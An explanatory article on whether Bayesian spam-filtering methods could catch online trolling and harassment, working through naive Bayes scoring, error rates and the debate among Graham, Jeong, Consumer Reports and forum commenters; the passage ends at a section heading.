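# Bayesian spam filters applied to online trolling: what they catch and how they are beaten

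## How a Bayesian spam filter works, and what trolling is

A Bayesian spam filter separates junk mail from legitimate mail by the words in each message. The user gives it two sets of old messages, one junk and one legitimate. The filter counts how often each word appears in each set and uses those counts to score every new message. It is named after Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising an estimate when new evidence arrives.

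Trolling is a loose term for the insults, threats and provocations that people post in comment sections and on social networks. In 2015 the technology journalist Sarah Jeong explored the idea of filtering these messages the way mail programs filter spam. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment*, a 2025 report written with the free-expression group PEN America, returns to the idea. Whether a spam filter could catch trolling depends on how it classifies messages and how much trolling can be recognized from the words.

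### Trolling, abuse and harassment

In the 1980s, "trolling" meant mild teasing of newcomers online. Since 2010, according to Hardaker (2013) in *Researching online abuse*, people have applied the word to everything from blunt disagreement to threats of rape and murder.

The linguist Claire Hardaker had earlier tried to define the word by studying how people on forums used it. For *Trolling in asynchronous computer-mediated communication* (2010), she collected nine years of posts, 186,470 in total, from a horse riders' newsgroup on Usenet, an early kind of public internet forum. She then read the more than 2,000 uses of "troll" or a variant of it. The four recurring themes were deception, aggression, disruption, and success, meaning whether anyone took the bait. She defines a troller as someone who poses as a sincere member of the group but really wants to disrupt it or start a fight, for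 amusement.

That definition depends on the writer's intention, which a troll has good reason to hide. Hardaker found only one post in the whole collection whose author declared an intent to troll, and she was not sure she believed the declaration.

The troll most familiar to the horse riders was polite and posed as a naive beginner with an emergency. The regulars had seen so many of these posts that one wrote a parody, which contains no rude words. Its author asks what is wrong with a horse that is lying on the ground barely breathing, explains that the vet will have to wait until next week, and signs off "Thanks in advance!" Members who suspected that a post like this came from a troll often answered anyway, because the horse might be real.

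Trolling means posting to provoke or disrupt, whatever the wording. Abuse is a message that insults, threatens, demeans or harasses a person or group. Readers can recognise "you idiot" as abuse without knowing the writer's motives. The two overlap only in part. The six trolling strategies in Hardaker's briefing range from deliberately wandering off topic, for instance by telling a Christian group to read Darwin, to threatening a named person with rape or murder. Between these are sneering at a typing error, insulting a singer on his fans' page, recommending a dangerous stunt, and telling the parents on a child's memorial page that the child deserved to die. Some of these are plainly abusive, and some would pass as ordinary conversation elsewhere. Abuse without trolling is also common, because a player who loses his temper and types "you idiot" usually means it.

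Harassment adds persistence or severity. Consumer Reports uses "abuse" and "harassment" interchangeably and adopts PEN America's definition, the "pervasive or severe targeting" of a person or group through harmful online behaviour. It cites a 2021 Pew Research Center survey in which 41% of regular internet users in the United States had experienced harassment. The distinction between "pervasive" and "severe" matters for a filter because pervasiveness depends on a series of messages. A filter that scores one message at a time can flag "you idiot" without detecting that it is the two-hundredth such message the target has received that day.

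In *Modeling Trolling in Social Media Conversations*, Mojica de la Vega and Ng collected about 1,000 Reddit comments that had drawn a reply containing the word "troll", and had annotators judge each comment's intention. The annotators found an obvious malicious or playful purpose in 347 comments, a concealed one in 115, and none in the rest. So about a quarter of the real trolling attempts were hidden. The true share is probably higher, since every comment in the sample had already made at least one reader suspicious.

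### Two inventions of the same filter

Junk mail is easier to define than trolling, and its senders' motives are simpler. Hardaker notes that a spammer usually wants money and presumably does not mean to annoy anyone, whereas a troll aims to annoy.

The first Bayesian mail filters date from 1998. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) proposed an alternative to filters that used hand-written rules. Users had to write those rules and update them as junk changed, and each rule gave only a yes or no, with no measure of confidence. The new filter learned from 1,538 sorted messages and gave each new message a probability of being junk. The paper also mentions a 1997 program that detected "flames", or hostile messages, using hand-picked features instead of the full text.

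The method became widely known four years later through *A Plan for Spam*, an essay by the programmer Paul Graham (2002). Graham had spent six months writing rules by hand. One rule, which looked for the word "click", caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly caught 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam was hard to catch, and stricter rules caught more legitimate mail. He then tried simple word statistics, without knowing of the 1998 work, and they did better than his rules. He was optimistic about the method because he thought spammers could get around any other barrier but would still have to deliver their message.

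### From word counts to a probability

The filter's arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. As an invented example, suppose a gaming site's moderators have sorted 20,000 old comments into 1,000 abusive and 19,000 acceptable ones.

The program first splits each comment into tokens, the units it will count. A token is usually a word, but the exact definition is a design choice. Graham's first version treated letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs as parts of tokens, and everything else as a separator.

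Next, the filter counts how many abusive and how many acceptable comments contain each token, and divides each count by the total number of comments in that category.

| Token | Abusive comments containing it (of 1,000) | Acceptable comments containing it (of 19,000) | How many times as likely in abuse | Token weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| you | 600 | 5,700 | 2 | +0.69 |
| idiot | 100 | 95 | 20 | +3.00 |
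| thanks | 10 | 1,520 | 1/8 | −2.08 |
| game | 20 | 1,520 | 1/4 | −1.39 |

All other words are neutral in this example: they occur at the same rate in both piles.

Rare tokens need an adjustment. Suppose "birthday" occurs in 40 acceptable comments and no abusive ones. The raw counts put the chance of finding it in an abusive comment at zero, and because the filter multiplies the chances for all the tokens together, "Happy birthday you idiot" could never count as abuse. The usual remedy, known as smoothing, is to add a small constant to every count. With a constant of one, the rate for abusive comments becomes 1 in 1,002 and the rate for acceptable comments 41 in 19,002. "Birthday" is then a little over twice as likely in an acceptable comment, which is a reasonable conclusion from 40 occurrences.

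Now Bayes' theorem. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds that the comment is abusive = (abusive ÷ acceptable comments overall) × (chance of these words in an abusive comment ÷ chance of these words in an acceptable one)

The first factor is the prior odds, here 1 to 19, that a moderator should assign to a comment before reading it. The second factor, the evidence, is hard to calculate directly. To find the chance of these exact words in an abusive comment, the program would have to look up how often that exact comment had occurred before, and most comments never have.

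The filter assumes that tokens are independent within each pile. Among abusive comments, for example, it treats "idiot" as equally likely whether or not "you" also appears. The chance of a whole comment is then the product of the chances of its tokens, all of which the program has already counted. A classifier that works this way is called a naive Bayes filter, where "naive" refers to the independence assumption.

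For "you idiot", the odds are 1/19 × 2 × 20 = 40/19, or about 2.1 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 0.68. For "thanks for the game you idiot", the filter also multiplies by 1/8 and 1/4, which lowers the odds to 40/608 and the probability to about 0.06, even though the insult is unchanged. Adding friendly words to get this result is called a good word attack.

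In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios, because long products of small numbers shrink below what a computer can represent. The logarithm of a token's ratio is its token weight, shown in the last column of the table. A positive weight is evidence of abuse, and a negative weight is evidence against it. The score for "You idiot" starts at −2.94, the logarithm of the prior odds, and adding 0.69 and 3.00 brings it to 0.75. The friendly words lower it to −2.72.

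"Idiot" has the strongest weight in the table, but acceptable comments outnumber abusive ones by so much that the word appears in 95 acceptable comments and 100 abusive ones. A comment containing only "idiot" would therefore score 0.51.

The filter also needs a threshold, the score above which it blocks a message or sets it aside. If wrongly flagging an acceptable message is *c* times as bad as letting an abusive one through, the filter does the least damage by flagging a message only when its probability of being abusive exceeds *c* ÷ (*c* + 1). The threshold is 0.5 when both mistakes are equally bad, so the filter flags "you idiot". It rises to 0.91 when a wrongful flag is ten times as bad, and "you idiot" goes through. Sahami and colleagues set their threshold at 99.9%, which by this formula makes losing one legitimate e-mail as bad as letting 999 pieces of junk into the inbox.

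### Graham's rules

Graham's version differs from the textbook method in several ways, nearly always to protect legitimate mail. He used about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages to give each token a spam probability, calculated as its rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and in legitimate mail. He arrived at most of the details by trial and error.

- He doubled every count from legitimate mail, so that a word had to be much commoner in spam to look guilty.
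- He ignored a token whose combined count, after the doubling, was below five.
- He kept every probability between .01 and .99, which does the work of smoothing.
- He gave a word that the filter had never met a probability of .4, on the reasoning that spam vocabulary is all too familiar.

When a message arrived, the program picked the fifteen tokens whose probabilities were furthest from a neutral .5. It multiplied their probabilities together, did the same with their complements (one minus each probability), and divided the first product by the sum of the two products. In Graham's mail "sex" had a probability of .97 and "sexy" .99, so a message with both and no other evidence scored 99.97%. The program classified anything over .9 as spam.

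The formula leaves out prior odds. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) explains that he treated spam and legitimate mail as equally likely because the proportion of spam he received varied so much from hour to hour. He adds that a filter facing a consistently high or low proportion could probably do better with a prior. This applies to a site where abuse is a small and steady minority. On the invented counts, Graham's rules, including the doubling, give "you idiot" a score of 0.91, just enough to flag it. The version that starts from odds of 1 to 19 gives 0.68.

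In 2003 he also refined the tokens by keeping capital letters and exclamation marks and labelling words by where they appeared, so that "free" in a subject line became a different token from "free" in the body. The vocabulary grew from about 23,000 tokens to 187,000. "Free" now had a spam probability of 65% in the body and 98% in the subject line.

### Why a false assumption does so little harm

The independence assumption is wrong because people write in phrases. If nearly everyone who types "idiot" in an abusive comment also types "you", then "you" adds almost no evidence once "idiot" is there, but the filter still doubles the odds for it.

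Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, examine the extreme case, in which one piece of evidence is an exact copy of another. The ideal classifier would ignore the copy, but naive Bayes counts it twice. They plot both classifiers' decisions for every possible strength of the evidence, and the decisions differ only in a couple of narrow bands where the evidence is nearly balanced.

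They explain that sorting messages is easier than estimating probabilities. Suppose the true probability that a message belongs to a class is 0.51, but the filter calculates 0.99 because it counted the same evidence several times. The estimate is terrible, but the filter still picks the more likely class because both numbers are above one half. Double counting tends to push a score further in the direction it was already going.

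They also tested the classifier on 28 standard data sets against three more sophisticated learning programs. It was more accurate than C4.5, a leading decision-tree program of the time, on 19 and less accurate on 9, and how interdependent the evidence was barely helped predict where it would win. None of the data sets was a collection of messages, so the results support the general principle more than filtering in particular. They also proved that the method, because it only adds up weights, cannot learn a rule such as "either word alone is an insult, but both together are a joke".

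The filter's probabilities are much less reliable than its decisions. Bennett (2000), in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates*, gives evidence that naive Bayes scores approach zero or one exponentially as a text gets longer, because the formula treats each added word as new information even though it often isn't. In the invented example, if the filter counts every occurrence of a token, "you idiot" scores 0.68 and "you idiot idiot" scores 0.98, though the repetition tells a reader almost nothing.

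Graham noticed that few messages scored in the middle of the range and concluded that it hardly mattered where he set the threshold. The clean separation was probably due partly to spam's peculiar vocabulary and partly to the overconfidence that Bennett describes. Sahami and colleagues did not believe their filter's probabilities were very accurate, and kept the 99.9% threshold only after examining the values it produced. The overconfidence builds up less over a one-line comment than over a long e-mail, but a score of 0.99 still does not mean that 99 in 100 comments with that score are abusive.

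### Counting the mistakes

A filter can flag an acceptable message, which is a false positive, or let through an abusive or junk message, which is a false negative. No single figure measures both kinds of error.

A trial by Sahami and colleagues illustrates the standard measures. They trained their filter on a year of one person's mail and then applied it to the 222 messages that arrived the following week, of which 45 were junk. It flagged 39 messages, 36 of them junk. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unwanted, here 36 out of 39, or 92%. Recall is the share of unwanted messages that the filter flags, here 36 out of 45, or 80%. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 0.86. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a filter that flags everything gets a poor F-measure, because its recall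 is perfect but its precision is very low.

One of the three false positives was a message that began "Check out this spam..." and quoted the spam in full. The other two were news stories that used the word "hype". The recipient would not have missed any of them much.

In an earlier test on stored mail, using only words as evidence, the same team had reported 97.1% precision and 94.3% recall. Stored mail is easier to sort than incoming mail because people have already thrown away the newsletters and notices that look most like junk.

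Graham's figures are better still. In 2002 his filter was missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. In the month to 10 January 2003 it missed 4 of about 1,750 spams, and by then it had wrongly flagged a total of 5 of about 7,740 legitimate messages, or .06%. A 1998 filter by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin had caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. Graham attributes the gap mainly to their ignoring message headers, the technical lines that record a message's sender and route. He distrusted his own false-positive rate because the sample was so small. His figures also come from a single filter trained on his own mail, and a programmer's mail is full of words that spammers seldom use.

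The last measure is the base rate, the share of all messages that are abusive or, for mail, junk. When it is low, even a good filter can flag mostly innocent messages. In the one-week trial, the base rate was 20%, and the filter caught 80% of the junk and wrongly flagged 3 of 177 legitimate messages, or 1.7%. Suppose an abuse filter with the same error rates checked 10,000 comments, of which 5% were abusive. It would catch 400 of the 500 abusive comments and wrongly flag about 161 of the 9,500 others, so precision would drop from 92% to 71%. If only 1% were abusive, it would catch 80 and wrongly flag 168, so about two out of every three comments it flagged would be innocent.

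## The case for filtering abuse like spam, and the case against

A filter that flags two innocent comments for every abusive one would do a lot of damage if it deleted everything it flagged. It could still be useful if it moved the flagged comments to a separate folder or put them at the top of a moderator's reading list. Much of the argument about filtering abuse like spam depends on what happens to flagged comments, and people on opposite sides often assume different uses of the filter.

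Supporters want software to hide abuse from its targets, as mail programs hide junk. Opponents expect it to silence innocent people while determined abusers get through. Some people who run comment sections want software only to pick out comments for a human moderator to read.

### A message gives its sender away

The case for the proposal starts from Graham's premise that spammers can get around any other barrier but still have to deliver their message. Graham argued that even a spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked would have to make his mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, and a sales pitch is hard to disguise. Graham predicted that spam would shrink to a friendly line and a web address, because the filter would leave room for little more.

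Graham expected filters to put many spammers out of business. In 2002 spam drew at best 15 responses per million messages, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. It was profitable only because sending a million messages could cost as little as $200. A filter that stopped 95% of spam would multiply the cost of reaching a given audience by 20. Graham thought people would stop sending spam altogether if filters got good enough.

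He also wanted each user to train their own filter with two delete buttons, one for spam and one for other mail. Each user could then decide what counted as spam, and a spammer who got past one person's filter would know little about anyone else's.

Bayesian filtering seems to suit insults too, since an insult fails if the target doesn't notice it. Jeong (2015) makes this argument in *The Internet of Garbage* by contrasting harassment with litspam, the broken poetry and nonsense sentences that spammers adopted to get past Bayesian filters. Harassers can't do the same, she writes, because harassment has to have an emotional effect on the reader.

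That argument works well against gibberish but less well against clever insults. A sales pitch has to make sense to strangers, but an insult only has to make sense to one person, who may share a history with the writer that isn't in the filter's data. Graham's economic argument doesn't carry over either, because time spent getting around a filter costs a spammer money, while a troll may enjoy it. Jeong sees the lack of a profit motive as an advantage, and expects the contest between harassers and filters to stay far smaller than the one over spam.

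### Three proposals for Twitter

In *AlgorithmFilter*, a question posted to the advice site Ask MetaFilter on 9 February 2015, dis_integration (2015) asked why Twitter couldn't use Bayesian filtering against harassment, when spam had not been a problem for the writer in at least ten years. dis_integration conceded that a filter would treat the symptom and not the cause, but asked whether the obstacle was technical or only a lack of will.

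Another user, protocoach, thought the idea could work. After the hockey player Joel Ward knocked the Boston Bruins out of the playoffs, people sent him racist tweets that used the same slurs with the same hashtags, and protocoach thought many of the senders probably followed similar accounts. Twitter also had hundreds of billions of tweets to train a filter on.

Aredridel (2014), in *Strong suggestions for structurally combatting online harassment*, had already proposed applying the statistical methods of spam fighting to unusual behaviour rather than to what the messages say. According to Aredridel, a particularly telling sign is that a user reported for harassment keeps making first contact with new people.

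*A simple 3-step plan to prevent abuse on Twitter*, a note on the code-sharing site GitHub, proposes a Bayesian filter that would weigh the words of a tweet together with the account's age, number of tweets, recipients and spam reports. Twitter would privately mark anyone who often received tweets from suspected abusers as a target. If an account triggered the filter while writing to a target, Twitter would suspend it automatically, and its owner would have to fill in a form explaining why it should be restored. The people who write to a target most often presumably include her friends, some of whom swear at her affectionately, so they would run a high risk of suspension.

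### Harassment as garbage

Jeong's argument is broader and more cautious than these plans. She starts by noting that every website removes garbage, which she defines as whatever a community doesn't want. Even the most permissive sites do this. The anonymous forum 4chan forbids users to publish other people's addresses, and the Silk Road, an illegal drug market, refused listings for guns.

People agree about spam more than about any other kind of garbage, but they did not always. On early chat systems, "spamming" could mean repeating a line until everyone else's conversation scrolled off the screen. As late as 1996, a guide to Usenet abuse listed spam, flaming and off-topic posts as things that were not abuse. The meaning of "spam" later narrowed, and Jeong thinks "harassment" is now the kind of catch-all that "spam" was then, a word each side of a quarrel uses against the other.

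Jeong also finds that abuse and spam work alike. A big harassment campaign fills the target's inbox until she can't use it. Jeong compares this to a crude, handmade version of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sends spam on command. An organiser starts the campaign, perhaps from several fake accounts, and many who join have no interest of their own in the target. Some copy and paste lines that others have written for them. A spam filter should be good at catching that kind of repetition.

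But Jeong rejects copying anti-spam technology directly. She writes that it is hard enough to calibrate for mail without stifling political speech, and would be harder to calibrate for harassment. She also thinks it wouldn't work, because harassment happens on a smaller scale than spam and comes from different people with different motives. She does conclude from spam that code can do some of the work that companies leave to manual deletion, bans and the law.

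Jeong's main examples are tools that Twitter users chose to install. Block Together let people share lists of accounts to block. GG Autoblocker estimated how likely an account was to belong to Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world, and blocked the likely ones. Blocked people could keep posting, and their posts stayed up, but users who had blocked them no longer saw them. She thinks such filters are far too blunt for a company to impose on everyone.

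Jeong is as interested in design as in filtering. The makers of the online game League of Legends turned off chat between opponents by default but let players turn it back on. Within a week, negative chat had fallen by more than 30% and positive chat had risen by nearly 35%. This before-and-after comparison over two weeks can't rule out other causes, but the change is large for a setting that doesn't involve analyzing what players write. Gayla reports in *'Internet of Garbage' Author Discusses Online Harassment* that Jeong, speaking at Harvard later in 2015, complained that the debate focused too much on deletion and told the audience, "Deletion isn't victory."

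### The quarantine folder

Consumer Reports and PEN America published the most detailed version of the idea in May 2025. Ms. Magazine presented it to general readers in *What If Social Media Filtered Abuse Like It Filters Spam?* (2025). The comparison in that headline is only partly accurate, because neither Jeong nor Consumer Reports proposes a naive Bayes filter. Consumer Reports says it uses spam, as Jeong does, "not literally, but as metaphor". Its proposal borrows the spam folder but doesn't specify how the software would decide what goes into it.

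The folder is a quarantine that holds flagged messages separately for the recipient to review or ignore. The proposal has three phases.

- **Detection.** A filter examines each incoming reply, comment or direct message and either shows it to the user as normal or sends it to quarantine. The filter could be anything from the user's own list of banned words to a machine-learning system that adapts to one person.
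- **Review.** The quarantined messages collect in one dashboard, perhaps blurred until the user chooses to look. She can open the dashboard, ignore it, or let a friend or employer go through it for her.
- **Action.** She or her helper can return a message to the normal feed, report it to the platform, or block or mute the sender. If nobody does anything, the dashboard still holds a record, which Consumer Reports wants platforms to keep even when the sender deletes the original.

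Parts of a spam-style system for abuse already exist. The streaming site Twitch holds suspicious chat messages until the streamer or a moderator approves them, and offers four levels of strictness. Reddit offers volunteer moderators a harassment filter, which 72% of its largest communities had adopted by March 2025. But Consumer Reports found no major platform that gave every user one place to see everything the software had held back. An independent tool called Block Party came close on Twitter. It used simple rules, such as setting aside mentions from strangers, and let users appoint helpers to review the results. Its maker withdrew it after Twitter, now called X, changed the terms for outside software connecting to the site.

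Wrongly quarantining a comment does less harm than wrongly deleting it. Deletion takes the comment away from every reader, while quarantine hides it only from the target, who can still retrieve it and can loosen the filter she chose. One person who replied to dis_integration could "barely imagine" the backlash against a company that muted users before investigating. Quarantine avoids most of that backlash because the company doesn't mute anyone on behalf of the public.

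A filter that quarantines comments can use a lower threshold than one that deletes them. If wrongly deleting a comment is ten times as bad as missing an insult, the filter should act only when the probability of abuse is above 0.91. If wrongly quarantining a comment is only as bad as missing an insult, the threshold drops to 0.5, which is low enough to quarantine "you idiot".

Whether wrongly quarantining a message is only as bad as letting abuse through depends on the message. Mail programs have spam folders too, but Graham still thought that, for most users, missing a legitimate e-mail was an order of magnitude worse than receiving spam. That ratio again gives a threshold of 0.91, close to the 0.9 he used. A stranger's comment on a video usually matters less than an e-mail, but a private message may matter just as much. Quarantine also does little to reduce the harm of wrongly filtering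 a private message, because the target is its only reader.

Graham also warned that false positives become more dangerous as filters improve, because people stop checking the spam folder when the filter is rarely wrong. People have another reason not to check a folder full of abuse. Andrew Losowsky, who runs Coral, a comment system for news sites, told Consumer Reports that checking an early spam folder meant wading through fake Viagra ads, and that wading through personal abuse takes a very different emotional toll. So targets of abuse either lose the messages that were filtered by mistake or have to read the insults around them. Consumer Reports' best suggestion is to have a friend check the folder, which only helps people who have a friend willing to do it.

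### The intention behind the words

Most people who replied to dis_integration doubted that a filter would work. One objected that some harassment looks a lot like arguing in good faith, and another that no filter could remove the harassment without a lot of collateral damage. The user aparrish made a more fundamental objection, that "harassment does not inhere in the text, but in the intention behind it". A filter that examines only the text will treat two messages with the same words alike, even if their intentions differ. A harasser can therefore always find wording that gets through and still hurts.

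Harassment can also happen without a written message. aparrish's examples include a follow request on Instagram, an anonymous photo upload, a check-in on a location-sharing app and an account registered under a particular username. A determined harasser will use whatever channel is open, and a word filter covers only some channels.

The horse riders Hardaker studied are good evidence for aparrish's view. The troll they knew best wrote polite questions, and even after years of practice the regulars could not be sure of his motives.

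One reply from proponents is that the recipient can't see the sender's intention either. She judges by the words, the sender and their past exchanges, and a filter that learns from her choices only has to predict those choices. This works better for abuse than for trolling, because someone who is still unsure whether a post is sincere doesn't know how to label it.

The other reply is that a filter needn't catch everything. protocoach suggested flagging only unmistakable abuse, such as "Kill yourself" or "you are a" followed by one of a short list of slurs. Even if that caught only half the abuse, protocoach argued, someone like Anita Sarkeesian, a video game critic who received floods of threats, would be glad to be rid of that half. News Sniffer's *Is spam free speech?* similarly quotes Lainna Fader of Newsweek, who said that no technology will end online abuse but some technical changes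 might greatly reduce it.

Under this defence, a filter doesn't have to catch the hard cases. That removes most of the reason to use a statistical method, because a moderator could write protocoach's list by hand in an afternoon. It also means the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since aparrish agreed that Twitter should give people better tools for filtering messages by content or by sender.

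### The comparison with Content ID

Two months before the MetaFilter question, Jessica Valenti started a similar argument, based on copyright enforcement, when she wrote in a Guardian column that Twitter, Facebook and Google could stop harassment "tomorrow" if they wanted to. As evidence that companies act fast when money is at stake, she cited Content ID, which YouTube uses to scan uploaded videos for copyrighted material.

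Techdirt's *No, Tech Companies Can't Easily Create A 'ContentID' For Harassment* (2014) argued against this as a plan, drawing on Jeong's reply to Valenti. Content ID compares a video with a database of known works. No such database exists for harassment, and finding it takes a series of subjective judgements. Even at its easier job, Content ID lets plenty of infringing videos through and takes down legitimate ones, including one whose background birdsong matched an avant-garde song that also had birds in it. Techdirt expected a harassment filter to make far more mistakes of both kinds, shutting down legitimate conversations while doing little to stop harassers.

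Cory Doctorow took the same side in Boing Boing's *Tech companies should do something about harassment, but not this* (2014). In the comments, he pointed out that victims of harassment often need to quote it, so a filter that blocked the most abusive language would also block their descriptions of what happened. A reader predicted that trolls would goad their victims into triggering the filter and being silenced.

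Valenti replied in the same Boing Boing discussion that she had never proposed a Content ID for harassment and had mentioned it only as an example of what companies do for money. Her column, as Techdirt quotes it, supports her. In it she asks why companies that protect intellectual property don't protect their users, but she doesn't say how they should do it.

The objection is still a good one against any filter that removes posts, but it is much weaker against quarantine. A video that Content ID takes down is gone for everybody, and its maker has to appeal to get it back. Jeong thought such a process would be hopeless for harassment because the target would have to argue each case. With quarantine there is no appeal, since the target decides. If a victim quoted her abusers, her post might land in another user's quarantine folder, but it would stay up. Trolls could no longer get her silenced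 by goading her, though they could still get her posts hidden from people with strict filters.

Techdirt's other prediction, that a filter would let most harassment through, doesn't depend on what happens to flagged comments. Content ID's mistake with birdsong isn't much evidence for it, because Content ID looks for copies of particular recordings, while a statistical filter generalises from examples.

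It is harder to settle whether companies lack the will to stop abuse. Techdirt reasoned that a real solution would be such a strong selling point that companies would rush to adopt it. Many of the people Consumer Reports interviewed said that stopping abuse was not a high priority, and some added that abuse looks like engagement to a company that sells advertising. Others, including Yoel Roth, a former head of trust and safety at Twitter, said that advertisers push platforms to moderate more. Twitter took seven years to add a button for reporting abuse inside its app, and added it after a public outcry. A report button isn't technically difficult, so priorities must explain at least some of the delay.

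### What spam has that abuse lacks

Spam filters have a lot of help. The user michaelh gave dis_integration a list of the differences between filtering spam and filtering abuse, and Consumer Reports, which supports the proposal to filter abuse like spam, gives a longer one.

| | Spam | Abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Bots send it to as many people as possible | Often goes from one person to one other |
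| Feedback | The first recipients' reports can protect the rest | Few people see any one message, so there is little to learn from |
| Links | Usually contains a web address that software can check | Usually needs none |
| Senders | Spam accounts typically post nothing else | Abusive accounts post mostly ordinary comments |
| Definition | Users and platforms largely agree | Users, platforms and campaigners often disagree |
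| Harm | Comes from reading and responding | Can happen even if the target never looks |

Graham found that about 95% of the spam of 2002 contained a web address, which was nearly enough by itself to identify a message as spam. On Reddit, according to a study that Consumer Reports cites, only 2.9% of the comments from accounts that engage in abuse are toxic, so blocking such an account hides about 33 ordinary comments for each toxic one. A target might accept that trade-off for a stranger she never wanted to hear from, but a platform could hardly impose it on all the stranger's other readers.

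These differences do the most damage to the literal proposal to run a Bayesian filter on Twitter. That proposal would copy only the word counts, which are the less important part of a modern spam filter. Bayesian filtering deserves only part of the credit that dis_integration gave it for solving spam. By Jeong's account, Gmail's filter in 2015 worked by giving each sending domain a reputation, which it updated constantly from users' reports and automatic signals. michaelh said that the text of a spam message was a small part of the data Google could analyse, and that tweets have almost no content in them.

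Proponents answer the rows on volume and feedback by arguing that many attacks do come in bulk. When a mob attacks one person, the messages arrive together and often share their wording. Anika Navaroli, a former Twitter policy employee, told Consumer Reports about severe harassment that drove several prominent Black women off the site. Twitter was assessing the posts one by one, when it could have treated the whole attack as spam. Even a sceptic in the MetaFilter thread allowed that a filter might detect large, mob-style attacks. The argument about bulk doesn't cover a former friend or ex-partner who harasses someone alone.

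To make up for missing links and ambiguous senders, Consumer Reports suggests that software check whether an account is new, whether it has friends in common with the recipient, how many people have blocked it, and whether several accounts share one internet address. The history between the two people would help most. These signals are all plausible, and none depends on counting words. Each time proponents answer one of these objections, they move further from Graham's filter and closer to Aredridel's.

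Their answer on definitions is stronger. Jeong's history shows that people once disagreed about spam as well, and Graham's two delete buttons let users decide for themselves. Consumer Reports likewise wants users to adjust the filter's strictness, and cites a study whose participants disagreed about the toxicity of 85% of the comments they examined. Such disagreement is a serious problem for a filter shared by everyone, but much less so for personal filters. However, a personal filter has only one person's labels to learn from. Graham had about 4,000 spams in his own mail. To collect as many insults, a person would have to suffer most of what the filter was supposed to prevent, so in practice she would have to start with other people's labels and adjust them.

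### Harm that a folder can't hide

Proponents most readily concede the objection in the bottom row of the table. Roth distinguishes perspectival harm, which depends on the target seeing the message, from global harm, which happens regardless. He told Consumer Reports that if someone calls him an idiot, it makes him sad, but if he never sees it, "ignorance is bliss". Quarantine deals with perspectival harm completely, as it does with most spam.

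Hiding a post from its target does not protect them from doxing, the publication of someone's private details. If a stranger posts a woman's home address, hiding the post from her leaves it visible to everybody who might turn up at her door. Public accusations can also ruin a person's reputation even if they are hidden from that person. Slurs under one person's posts can frighten others who share that person's identity into keeping quiet, and moving the slurs to the target's spam folder does not help those other people.

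Quarantine can make matters worse, because targets can't act on threats they don't know about. Michelle Ferrier, the founder of TrollBusters, which helps journalists facing online abuse, warned that hiding messages can heighten a person's fear and risk.

Consumer Reports responds that platforms should still remove threats and private addresses for everyone, and that the folder should add to that work. The filter should also mark death threats and published addresses with a visible warning, so that the target or her helper sees them first. Several of the people interviewed thought that software could detect such messages more easily than ambiguous insults. That may be true of explicit threats, but people who rely on the warning will assume that unmarked messages contain no threats or published addresses, and a single missed threat could matter more than a hundred missed insults.

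### Sorting comments for moderators

Coral's software can score each comment for toxicity and flag those that reach a level the news site sets, but people make the decisions. Losowsky calls this "AI-assisted human moderation". Pack similarly writes in *Six lessons from the fight against spam* that automatic filters get pretty good with enough time and money, but that a good system still needs human judgement. Users will sometimes report messages as spam just because they dislike the sender, and people who are wrongly blocked need a real way to get their posts back.

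The filter in the earlier example checks 10,000 comments, catches 80 of the 100 abusive ones and wrongly flags 168 others. If it deletes what it flags, it silences the people who wrote those 168 innocent comments. If it quarantines them, the recipients miss those 168 unless they check the quarantine. If it passes them to a moderator, she reads 248 comments instead of 10,000, lets the 168 through, and never sees the 20 abusive comments that the filter missed.

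She could catch more of those 20 by lowering the threshold, since an unnecessary read takes so little time, but the extra reading adds up quickly when the words carry little evidence. In the invented example, "thanks for the game you idiot" scored 0.06. A comment whose only evidence is the word "you" scores 0.10, so a moderator who wanted to see the first comment would also have to read a large share of the site's harmless conversation.

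Opponents of automatic filtering have the least reason to object when a person checks the context before the site removes a comment. Supporters object that human review is hard to scale. Leigh Honeywell, who runs the online safety company Tall Poppy, told Consumer Reports that human moderators understand nuances that software misses, but that social networks are too big to hire enough of them. Supporters also point out that someone still has to read the abuse. Jeong quotes a former YouTube moderator who said that everybody in the job "hits the wall" after three to five months. And a site has to choose between holding suspicious comments until a moderator has time, which delays the innocent ones, and publishing them first, which means the target may see the abuse before the moderator does.

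### Where the three views part

protocoach's modest proposal needs plenty of abuse to be obvious from its words, and so does any filter that deletes. If only a small part of it is, a word filter will either miss most abuse or sweep up a great deal else, and even the moderator's sorted list will be a poor guide. Some researchers have measured this, so it need not remain a matter of opinion.

Graham expected that disguising spam to get past a filter would ruin the sales pitch, and Jeong thinks too much disguise would ruin an insult. aparrish thinks a determined harasser will always find a wording that still hurts. They could all be right about different people, since a bored stranger may give up after one blocked message while an obsessive ex-partner may try fifty.

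A filter is also only as good as its labels, and whoever supplies the labels decides what counts as abuse. If the filter learns from a personal folder, the target supplies them. She knows best what hurts her but can provide few examples. If the filter is platform-wide, anyone with a report button may supply them, including the abusers, which is Pack's worry.

The three disagree most about context. If moderators often need to know who is speaking to whom before they can judge a comment, software that scores each message on its own will make mistakes that changing the threshold can't fix. Quarantine reduces the harm from those mistakes but not their number.

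Large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, may change some of these answers. They can take in a whole conversation, while a Bayesian filter counts words. That could address michaelh's complaint that a tweet contains almost nothing to analyse. The models wouldn't take down a post that reveals the target's home address but is hidden from the target, or make two people agree on whether a joke was an insult.

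## How much abuse a word-counting filter catches

Players of SpaceOrigin, a French online strategy game, can report abusive messages, and moderators decide whether each report is justified. *Impact Of Content Features For Automatic Online Abuse Detection* (Papegnies, Labatut and colleagues, 2017) uses those decisions to test a filter built around naive Bayes. It also gives the total number of messages in the game's database, so we can estimate the filter's effect on the whole site.

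### A naive Bayes filter inside a larger one

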